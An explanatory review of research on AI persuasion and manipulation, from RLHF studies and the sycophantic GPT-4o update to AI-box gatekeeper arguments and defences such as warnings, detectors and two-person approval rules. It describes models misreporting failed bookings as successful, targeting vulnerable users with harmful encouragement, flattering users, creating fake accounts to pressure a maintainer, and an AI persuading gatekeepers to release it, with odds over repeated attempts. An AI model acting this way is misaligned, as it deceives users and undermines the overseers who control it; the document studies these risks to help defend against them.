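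People may not have firm preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people choose between unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91 percent of the swaps.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers they accepted as right.

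| What the model learned from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers to questions about passages | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| People's general preferences between chatbot replies | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Whether a program passed two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after training than on those written before, so they had not become lazy.

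Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later reviewed the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The researchers had cut the passages so short during training that about 87 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The model that supplied the ratings never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

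Chandna and colleagues repeated the training from the second row of the table, this time with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer became less accurate as its ratings rose. The newer model may partly explain the result, because the original problem did not return when they shortened the passages again. They did not rerun the other two kinds of training or repeat the tests with people.

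Their criticism concerns why the models became misleading, and it gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training would have the same effect, or one as large. But the readers in the original experiment had the passages, and they still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers after the models were trained. That remains evidence that a hurried supervisor can accept a well-argued mistake even when he could check it.

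### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues consider it clear that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. A user may click a thumbs-up because he heard what he hoped to hear. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users were more likely than average to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions.

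*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what could happen if developers relied on such ratings. The researchers trained a small model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking system failed in a way the user couldn't see. The model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error brought poor ratings.

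In another setting, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who tested it on typical users would have found little wrong. Real users may not behave like the simulated ones, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but it didn't measure how often companies' training does.

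This case lies between agreeable text and a deliberate plan. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but training had selected its words for their effect on users, so in that sense it aimed at approval. The same training can also favour statements that are true but misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after training on feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's replies received the highest rating. In a marketplace test, the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and selectively presented truths.

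In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided the model's training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the users' approval, and completed the release on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update three days later and described the launch as "the wrong call".

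The people who approved the release could have kept GPT-4o out of general use. They approved it because trial users liked it, but the behaviour those users liked may have been part of the problem. Flattery could influence the ratings OpenAI used to decide whether the model was ready, just as it could influence the ratings used in training. By OpenAI's account, nobody intended this, and nothing in that account suggests that GPT-4o aimed to get itself released.

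### A model that deceived people to finish a task

During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and the institute's *Incident Report* says the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. In other reported cases from 2026, such as the one in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, models got past restrictions by technical means, which suggests that conversation is not always the easier route.

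## Whether a more intelligent AI would be much more persuasive

In July 2026, a model used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. A more intelligent model might have persuaded the maintainer, or the maintainer might have refused whatever it wrote. People who fear manipulation through conversation usually assume that more intelligent models will be more persuasive, and therefore that experiments on existing models understate what later ones will do.

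### The argument from ability

The reasoning behind that assumption has four steps.

1. Persuasion is a skill, which some people have more of than others.
2. Skills of this kind improve with intelligence, because a more intelligent persuader can think of more things to say and better predict how the listener will take them.
3. The best human persuaders fall well short of the best possible persuader.
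4. An AI far more intelligent than people would therefore persuade far better than any of them.

The first step is easy to accept, but the second is less certain, since someone can be brilliant at mathematics and bad at persuading people. People often support the third by pointing to remarkable individuals. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a telephone. One reader objected that robbers surrounded by police have good reasons to surrender anyway. Another thought that such skill comes from long practice in a narrow field rather than from general intelligence. A third reader offered an example closer to AI boxing, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards and through them contacted a terrorist group outside. These cases show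 that some people can achieve more by talking than most of us expect, but they don't show how much more anyone could achieve.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the conclusion with an example from chess. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that we can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat any human player even though we don't know which moves it will make. Someone who can't imagine what an AI would say to him is in much the same position as Stockfish's opponent.

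By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, surprising moves should be even more likely in persuasion than in chess, because chess players know all the rules of their game, while people understand the human mind poorly. Someone who knew only that eyes detect light would not have guessed that two equal lines can look unequal, and the way people form beliefs may have similar quirks. But an AI would have to discover those quirks too. A chess program can play millions of practice games against itself under the real rules, while an AI that rehearses against an imaginary gatekeeper learns only what works on its own model of one.

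The conclusion also goes further than the steps before it, which imply that a more intelligent AI would persuade better, but not how much better. That depends on how much room there is to improve on human persuaders. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *Book Review*, covers only problems "where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". *The Power of Intelligence* gives tic-tac-toe as a game with almost no room for improvement, because people already play it nearly perfectly, and argues that there are also limits to predicting what a human brain will do. If a gatekeeper's answer depends on how he slept and what somebody said to him at breakfast, an AI at the other end of a terminal might be unable to predict it, however intelligent it was.

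### The dog and the bone

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman go through Bostrom's list of abilities that could help an AI gain power. They expect AI to become very good at hacking and technical research, but they are sceptical about social manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child has seen the "diminishing returns" of being more intelligent.

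One argument against expecting a more intelligent AI to be much more persuasive concerns long-term plans. Events become harder to predict the further ahead they are, and beyond some point even a very capable planner does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could plan six months ahead to change an operator's mind, but less of a reason to doubt that it could word today's request well or adjust tomorrow's after seeing how he answered.

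Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Executives and politicians persuade people for a living, so the figures suggest that success at persuasion doesn't require the very highest scores. However, all three groups were well above average, and a test taken by young recruits may miss much of what helps a politician. The gap between a doctor and a politician may also be tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a future AI.

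In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues more broadly that intellectuals overrate intellect because they forget how much trouble other people cause. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine almost alone, and depended on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. American health authorities had enormous resources during the Covid-19 pandemic but still couldn't get the public to wear masks as they advised. In stories about AI takeover, Elkus says, human unreasonableness always helps the machine instead of obstructing it. He grants that none of this decisively refutes the stories.

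His examples involve armies and whole populations. An AI that had to win over thousands of people and keep them cooperating would face the same difficulty, but one that needed a single approval from a tired supervisor would face much less. Putin's mistake is relevant even to the smaller task, because a text-only AI knows only what it learned in training and what people tell it. An operator who misleads it or leaves things out could spoil its plans without meaning to.

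A common reply to the dog example is that a more complex mind can be influenced in more ways. Words have no effect on a rock. A dog responds to tone of voice and to food, but not to an argument about its long-term interests. A person responds to arguments, promises, evidence, flattery and shame, and an AI can use all of these in writing.

The reply is right that a dog is a poor model of a gatekeeper, but a complex mind also has more ways to resist. A gatekeeper can ask why the AI wants something, remember that he promised to refuse, or call a colleague. Dogs are also easier to persuade than the example suggests, since a dog will readily give up a bone to somebody who has trained it for months or who offers it a piece of chicken. Both methods take some knowledge of dogs but not exceptional intelligence, so a good trainer will do better than a more intelligent person who knows little about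 dogs.

If people are similar, an AI's persuasiveness will depend more on what it has learned about influencing them than on how well it reasons in general. A more intelligent AI might learn this faster, given enough practice. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore makes a strong link between intelligence and persuasion less likely, but it doesn't rule out a link.

### Plausible falsehoods and absurd ones

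A middle view is that an AI might convince people of plausible falsehoods but not of absurd ones. It might convince a laboratory director that a careful engineer has been skipping safety checks, because she can't easily verify the claim and it fits what she knows about busy people. On this view, it wouldn't convince her that the engineer is a ghost, because she can dismiss that without checking anything.

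On this view, intelligence helps an AI persuade people mainly indirectly. If an AI has given a director excellent advice for a year, she trusts it and is more likely to believe a surprising claim it makes. If it also summarises her reports, it can choose which evidence she sees. Human advisers sometimes mislead their employers without being unusually persuasive too, but few control nearly everything their employers read.

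The middle view fits the quiz experiments, in which people gave up right answers about science and logic for wrong ones that an AI had made sound reasonable. This view is less comforting than it sounds, because an operator only has to believe something plausible to approve a dangerous request, namely that it is like the last fifty. A gatekeeper whose employer has told him that no request for release is ever legitimate would have to believe something much stranger to approve one.

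### What larger models and better training add

Researchers can test part of the argument from ability by comparing models of different sizes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write short messages about ten American political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 adults. They measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For a model with N parameters, the average effect in points was about

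5.8 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9 billion).

Each tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points, so going from 7 to 70 billion parameters gained as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, which costs far more. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the largest, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of early work, also reports that gains shrink as models become very large.

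A logarithm rises without limit, so this formula doesn't imply a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted one because coherence and staying on topic seemed to explain the trend. The smaller models often failed at one or the other, and once the researchers adjusted for this, size made no significant difference. The largest models already succeeded at both every time, so they could not become more persuasive by improving at either. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they tested only fixed messages from models that had not been trained to persuade. They acknowledged that such training might raise the ceiling.

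In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues examined model size and training together, this time in conversations. They measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training. The table shows the gains in points on the 100-point scale. The first two rows are predictions from a line fitted to all the models.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation | 1.6 |
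| A hundred times the computation | 3.2 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive draft reply (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with companies' own models | 0.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to the later stages of OpenAI's training. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Among models that companies had finished training in different ways, the researchers found no reliable connection between size and persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which reviews this research, also concludes that training methods matter more than size.

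If the fitted line continued, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computation. More computation alone therefore seems unlikely to produce an irresistible persuader. But computation is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The line also describes models available by May 2025 and may not hold for much more capable ones.

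Training for persuasion helped weaker models most. One with only 8 billion parameters shifted people's views by about 6 points on its own and about 9 points when a second model chose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model had learned from 56,283 conversations which replies change people's minds. For weaker models, choosing replies this way increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computation did. Training chatbots to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

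### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The results published in 2026 show no clear ceiling on persuasiveness, but they don't show it rising quickly either. The recent models that Chen and colleagues tested were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Telling the models to focus on information, the approach that had worked best in 2025, didn't make them more persuasive overall, although it did help Claude Sonnet 4. In the bookshop experiment, five models from different companies steered shoppers about equally well.

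The AI that debated British policy in 2026 shifted people's views by about 13 points. In 2024, researchers had estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for fixed messages, and in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 15.9 points for the best combination of model, instructions and training. The three figures come from different issues and participants, so their order means little.

Averages like these can also level off while an AI is still improving, because someone who already rates a proposal at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. For people who began by disagreeing, the 2025 estimate for the best combination was 26.5 points. A gatekeeper is more like these people than like the average volunteer, though he has much stronger reasons not to change his mind.

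One result from the debater experiments counts against the argument from ability. The AI lost its lead once the researchers held it to the coached debaters' speed and message length, and a more intelligent AI can't make people read faster. A more intelligent AI might choose better claims, but the AI in that experiment chose claims that worked no better than a good debater's.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention two other possible limits on persuasion. The first is that, according to some theories of communication, a person's opinions can shift only so far. The second is that few people may be willing to have a long, demanding conversation about politics with a machine outside a paid experiment. The second limit hardly protects operators, because they have to read what the AI writes.

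### Three hundred conversations

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could be dangerous without being vastly more persuasive than people. It acknowledges that adults are hard to convert because their existing beliefs compete with new ones, but notes that chatbots have already swayed some of them. An AI could also make up for a low success rate by trying often. It can run many copies of itself and work around the clock, as AI Frontiers notes in its summary of the book.

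Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of persuading a gatekeeper in any one conversation, and the result of one conversation doesn't affect the others. The chance that it fails in 300 conversations in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so it has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that half of all gatekeepers can never be persuaded, and that the other half are persuaded in 2 percent of conversations. The average chance per conversation is still 1 percent. But if the AI has all 300 conversations with one gatekeeper chosen at random, there is a 50 percent chance that he can never be persuaded. Otherwise the AI will almost certainly succeed, because the chance that all 300 conversations fail is 0.98^300, or about 0.2 percent. Its overall chance of success is therefore about 50 percent, and another thousand conversations would hardly change that.

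The table adds two more cases. In all four, the AI's chance in the first conversation is 1 percent.

| Who the AI talks to in 300 conversations | Chance of at least one success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Any gatekeepers, if every conversation is independent | 95 |
| One gatekeeper from the mixed group | 50 |
| 300 different gatekeepers from the mixed group, once each | 95 |
| One gatekeeper whose chance of giving way shrinks by 2 percent of its value after each refusal | 39 |

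The answer depends on whether the conversations are independent, because multiplying 0.99 by itself 300 times assumes that a refusal in one doesn't change the odds in the next. When the AI keeps talking to the same person, a refusal usually makes another more likely. If a gatekeeper from the mixed group has refused 100 times, there is about an 88 percent chance that he never gives way, and only about a 0.2 percent chance that he will give way next time. Whatever made him refuse before, such as a firm rule or a dislike of the system, will probably still be there in the next conversation. With 300 different people, the AI starts afresh each time, so the chance that at least one gives way is again 95 percent.

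But different people can refuse for the same reasons. If there is a 50 percent chance that a shared training course has made all 300 gatekeepers impossible to persuade, the AI's chance of success can't exceed 50 percent, however many it tries. If the gatekeepers instead share a weakness, an argument that works on one will probably work on the rest.

The chance can also change as the conversations go on. The last row of the table describes a gatekeeper who grows more suspicious, much as the quiz takers became harder for Claude to persuade after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer. An AI that remembers its failures might instead improve by dropping arguments the gatekeeper has already rejected.

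Greater intelligence would matter more in some of these cases than in others. If the conversations are independent, even a 0.23 percent chance in each gives the AI an even chance of succeeding at least once in 300, so a small improvement in a poor persuader makes a large difference. With one gatekeeper from the mixed group, doubling the success rate among people who can be persuaded, from 2 to 4 percent, leaves the overall chance at 50 percent. To raise it, the AI would have to persuade some of the people whom nothing had persuaded before. Supporters of the argument from ability expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to do that, and Barak and Edelman would presumably doubt it. To find out, researchers would have to try many times to persuade the same people, who would all need firm orders to refuse. The AI-box games come closest, but whether a gatekeeper gives way or holds out for one evening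 doesn't show what he would do on the hundredth.

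## Warnings, feedback and rules that reduce the risk

An employer can improve a gatekeeper's chances of refusing without knowing how persuasive AI will become. The employer can correct the gatekeeper's view of how easily an AI could persuade him, which may make him more careful. The employer can also organise the work so that one person's mistake doesn't let the AI out.

Telling people how others behave seems to do little. Learning Milgram's result made no clear difference to people's predictions about themselves. "Sponsored" labels barely changed which books people chose. A useful correction probably has to change what people believe about themselves.

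### Showing people their own mistakes

In 2002 the psychologists Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues published three studies of advertisements that appeal to authority. They taught students to ask whether the authority in an advertisement was a real expert on the product or, for example, a model dressed as a stockbroker. The students then found advertisements with false authorities less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. General suspicion would have made both less persuasive, so the students had learned to tell them apart. The second study found that the lesson also worked on new advertisements, after a delay and outside the laboratory.

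In the third study, which bears most directly on the claim about judgment, some students only heard that advertisements with false authorities could fool them. Others first judged such an advertisement, and the researchers then had them look back at their answers. Anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing learned that it had fooled them. These students resisted later deceptive advertisements the most. Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people resist when they believe both that a source is unfairly trying to manipulate them and that they are personally vulnerable.

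So correcting people's overconfidence can make them safer, at least against a trick they can recognise on sight. A fake stockbroker is easier to spot than manipulation by a chatbot that describes four software packages with slight reservations.

Many employers already use a version of the method from the third study. An employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email sees a page explaining the mistake. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported on an eight-month study of simulated attacks on about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percent lower than untrained ones, and most spent a minute or less on the training page. Sagarin's students had to work through their mistake, but the hospital employees could close the page, so showing people that they have been careless may help only if they stop to think about it.

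### How much a warning helps

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people could prepare for persuasion much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease, and he called this inoculation. He tested this with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. People who had read a weak attack on such a belief, along with answers to it, later resisted a stronger attack better than people who had not.

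Later researchers have used inoculation against misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people became better at recognising emotional manipulation, but became better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

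A warning is simpler, because it only tells you that someone is about to try to persuade you. Wood and Quinn combined earlier experiments on such warnings in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003). In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, people who had been warned moved towards the message's position by 0.38 standard deviations less than people who had not. It made little difference whether the warning named the topic or just mentioned the intent to persuade.

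The effects behind this average differed greatly between topics. In six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to participants, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic would soon affect them, as with a new examination at their own university, and by 0.01 when it wouldn't. Wood and Quinn think warnings work by making people prepare counterarguments, which they do only if they care about the outcome.

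Preparation also takes attention. In three experiments, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no detectable effect. All of the warnings in the review came within 15 minutes of the message, so the review provides no evidence that annual staff training works. A supervisor who hears a warning and then handles forty ordinary requests is much like the distracted participants. The manipulative request may also look too routine for him to care about.

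Warnings had the opposite effect when researchers measured opinions before the message arrived. In 20 studies, people who expected a message shifted their opinions towards it by 0.37 standard deviations. They shifted most when they expected an expert or a highly persuasive message, and the shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that people agree in advance so that they won't feel gullible when they give in later. An employer who tells gatekeepers that an AI can persuade anybody might therefore make some of them more willing to agree, though the effect seems to be brief.

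### A warning before talking with an AI

A short warning also helps people resist persuasion by a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had Americans read a few sentences before discussing politics with a chatbot. Participants read that AI models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

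In the first of two studies, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which either used facts or appealed to emotion to make its case. The researchers combined four opinions and a choice of which organisation should receive a $100 donation into a 100-point scale. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on that scale.

In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, although it is just possible that this was chance. A fuller warning, which also told some participants which side the model would argue for, reduced the effect by 3.5 points, not clearly more than the general warning.

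Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 60 percent. Slightly more than half of the change remained, even though participants had read the warning minutes earlier.

Some of that remaining change was probably not persuasion. The models usually argued against a participant's starting view, and extreme answers drift towards the middle even without persuasion. No warning could prevent that drift, so this one may have removed more than half of the persuasion itself. But people who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them might be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

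The fuller warning put people in roughly the position of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, who knew the AI's goal before the conversation began. If that knowledge protected people completely, the fuller warning should have worked far better than the general one.

### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

A warning beside the suspicious sentence might avoid the problem of distraction. Researchers tested two such prototypes on people in 2026, with encouraging but limited results.

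Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful belief without revealing that aim. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could open a tag to see the manipulative words, the tactic and whose interest it might serve.

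People without these aids moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, and people with them moved 3.3. This 78 percent reduction is much larger than the one from a general warning. However, the experiment had no group that saw only the opening notice, so the notice may have caused much of the reduction.

A bigger problem is that the tags came from the chatbot itself. It planned which tactic to use before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. An AI that was hiding its aim from its operators would not give them this information. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. The 78 percent therefore shows how much people could gain from a reliable detector, which the researchers did not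 have.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues did use a working detector. In their experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained a scripted manipulation, such as flattery or a slanted comparison of two hotels. In two of the five conditions, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the detector found something suspicious. The table gives average percentages for the 30 people in each condition.

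| What people got | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative replies they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7 | 3.7 |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| A briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3 | 10.7 |
| An alert they could dismiss | 53.7 | 4.3 |
| An alert they had to answer in writing | 63.0 | 0.7 |

Only the alert that people could dismiss produced a statistically clear improvement over no help. In one choice, half of the people without help picked a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its rival, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the alerts. With 30 people in each group, the study was too small to establish which form of help was best, and the difference between the two kinds of alert could easily be chance.

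The alerts changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Four in five participants across the experiment flagged nothing. This is encouraging for designers, because an aid may work even on people who can't explain what was wrong. But employers can't judge such an aid by asking staff how much manipulation they noticed.

### The price of suspicion

The warning system gave too many alerts. People who could dismiss the alerts saw about 13 of them in 28 replies, and nearly a third of these came at points where the script contained no manipulation. With alerts on almost half of the replies, people may have become wary of everything the chatbot suggested. The researchers counted how often people followed manipulative suggestions, so the result doesn't show whether people also turned down good ones.

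Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests a year, of which 10 are manipulative, and approves 90 percent of both kinds. A frightening training course makes him more suspicious of every request, and his approval rate falls to 60 percent for both kinds. He now stops 3 more manipulative requests but rejects 297 more legitimate ones. His colleagues will soon complain, and he will probably go back to approving nearly everything.

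Some of those rejected requests might have prevented harm. A guard who has learned never to believe a stranger in overalls will also turn away a repairman sent because the boiler really is about to burst. An operator who ignores an AI's accurate report of a security flaw leaves it for somebody else to exploit.

The evidence on whether warnings cause such general distrust is mixed. Orchinik and Rand estimated that trust in generative AI fell by less than 1 point in 100, which was not a significant change. In the study by Smith and colleagues, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups once participants learned what the chatbot had been doing. But both studies measured trust as an attitude, and neither measured whether people went on to reject accurate advice. Political opinions are poorly suited to measuring that, because there is often no right answer. A better test would be to warn people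 before a quiz in which the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then count how often they reject its correct answers and accept its wrong ones.

A good result might look like the one in Sagarin's first study, where students became less receptive to false experts and more receptive to real ones. This happened because they were taught what to check instead of being told to be suspicious.

### Rules that work when nobody notices anything

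All of these methods depend on the operator recognising a suspicious message or at least hesitating over it. A rule can protect him when he does neither. If a system requires two people to approve new access, an AI that has convinced one of them still needs the other's approval.

However, the system has to enforce the rule. Clorox's help desk also had a written rule, but the company says the workers ignored it. Software that blocked them from continuing until someone entered proof of identity would have left less to their judgment.

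A second reviewer helps more when his judgment is independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose each of two reviewers would approve a manipulative request 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it once in 400 times. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes because he trusts the first, both will approve it about once in 40 times, which is still half as often as a single reviewer would.

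Second checks in hospitals can easily lose their independence. In 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published a study of nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check many of these doses. In more than 90 percent of the required checks, the first nurse had already told the second something that might influence the answer, and only about 1 percent of the checks were independent. Where checks were compulsory, the researchers found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors. The emergency teams that followed a senior doctor's wrong order half the time had a similar problem, because everyone had heard the same order from the same doctor.

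The second reviewer should therefore be someone who took no part in the conversation, and should see the request and the underlying records before hearing the first reviewer's opinion. They should also not rely on the AI's summary, because reading it would expose them to the AI's influence too. Even so, each reviewer may be less careful because they expect the other to catch mistakes.

A compulsory delay before acting also helps, because it removes time pressure. Dr Smith got Hofling's nurses to prepare an overdose partly by being in a hurry. A delay is less likely to help by letting persuasion fade, because the effect can take months to wear off. Waiting a day is useful mainly because it gives the operator time to sleep, look something up or talk to someone.

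Some evidence from computer security supports delaying risky actions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which security prompts that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Their own alert, which required a written reply, did not clearly help, possibly because it interrupted people repeatedly, even when nothing was wrong. A delay could instead apply only to the few actions that are hard to undo. An exception for emergencies would weaken the rule, because a manipulator can always claim an emergency.

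The third safeguard is to check the AI's claims against facts it doesn't control. If an AI tells a supervisor that the database team has approved a change, he can ask the team, using contact details from the company directory, not the AI's message. The check has to be compulsory, because half of the unaided people in the Paris experiment chose the worse hotel although they could have looked up its rating and price. Regular checks also give operators feedback, which taught people in the quiz experiments how far to trust an assistant.

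Before consulting the AI, an operator can also write down what he intends to decide and what would change his mind. Without a note, he may not realise that his view has changed. A reviewer could compare the note with the final decision and ask about any difference.

These rules slow work down, and the evidence for them comes from hospitals and offices rather than from laboratories that confine an AI. They would make sense mainly for decisions like widening an AI's access or switching off its monitoring, which are rare enough for two people to consider properly.

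### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU treat manipulation

AI companies publish documents that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's document, the Preparedness Framework, tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations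 of misuse.

Critics disagreed about what the change meant. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks OpenAI was still researching. He also criticised a general policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". He mainly meant autonomous AI, but the objection applies equally to the proposer of 2002.

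Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially "in identified high stakes contexts". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company included manipulation because early research had led it to place manipulation among four areas in which future models seemed most likely to pose severe risks.

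Google DeepMind also tests for manipulation by assessing people before and after they talk with a model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to material without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. The researchers measured how often a model tried to manipulate people and how well it succeeded. In March 2026 the company still called its capability level for manipulation exploratory, and it kept the level in the version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* published in April.

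European law treats manipulation partly as a threat to people's freedom to decide for themselves. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act by following a separate code of practice, which requires them to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

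Because of that code, OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, lists it beside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework defines three levels of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence than testing it beforehand, particularly against influence operations. The Preparedness Framework remained in use alongside the newer document. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated the new models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

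### Underestimation or a considered judgment

OpenAI's position looks mostly like a considered judgment about propaganda. A campaign to sway voters works slowly, other people can respond to it, and investigators may learn more by watching real accounts than by testing a model in advance. Persuasion could still be harmful and common. To show that OpenAI underestimates it, a critic would need both the company's estimate of how likely such harm is and a good estimate of the actual likelihood.

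The case for relying on monitoring has become weaker in one respect, because experiments on AI persuasion, including Google DeepMind's own, show that developers can measure it before release. OpenAI's experience with the flattering GPT-4o update supports both sides. The company finished releasing the update ten days after it dropped the persuasion category. Its standard evaluations missed the problem, but reactions after the release revealed it, and the company withdrew the update.

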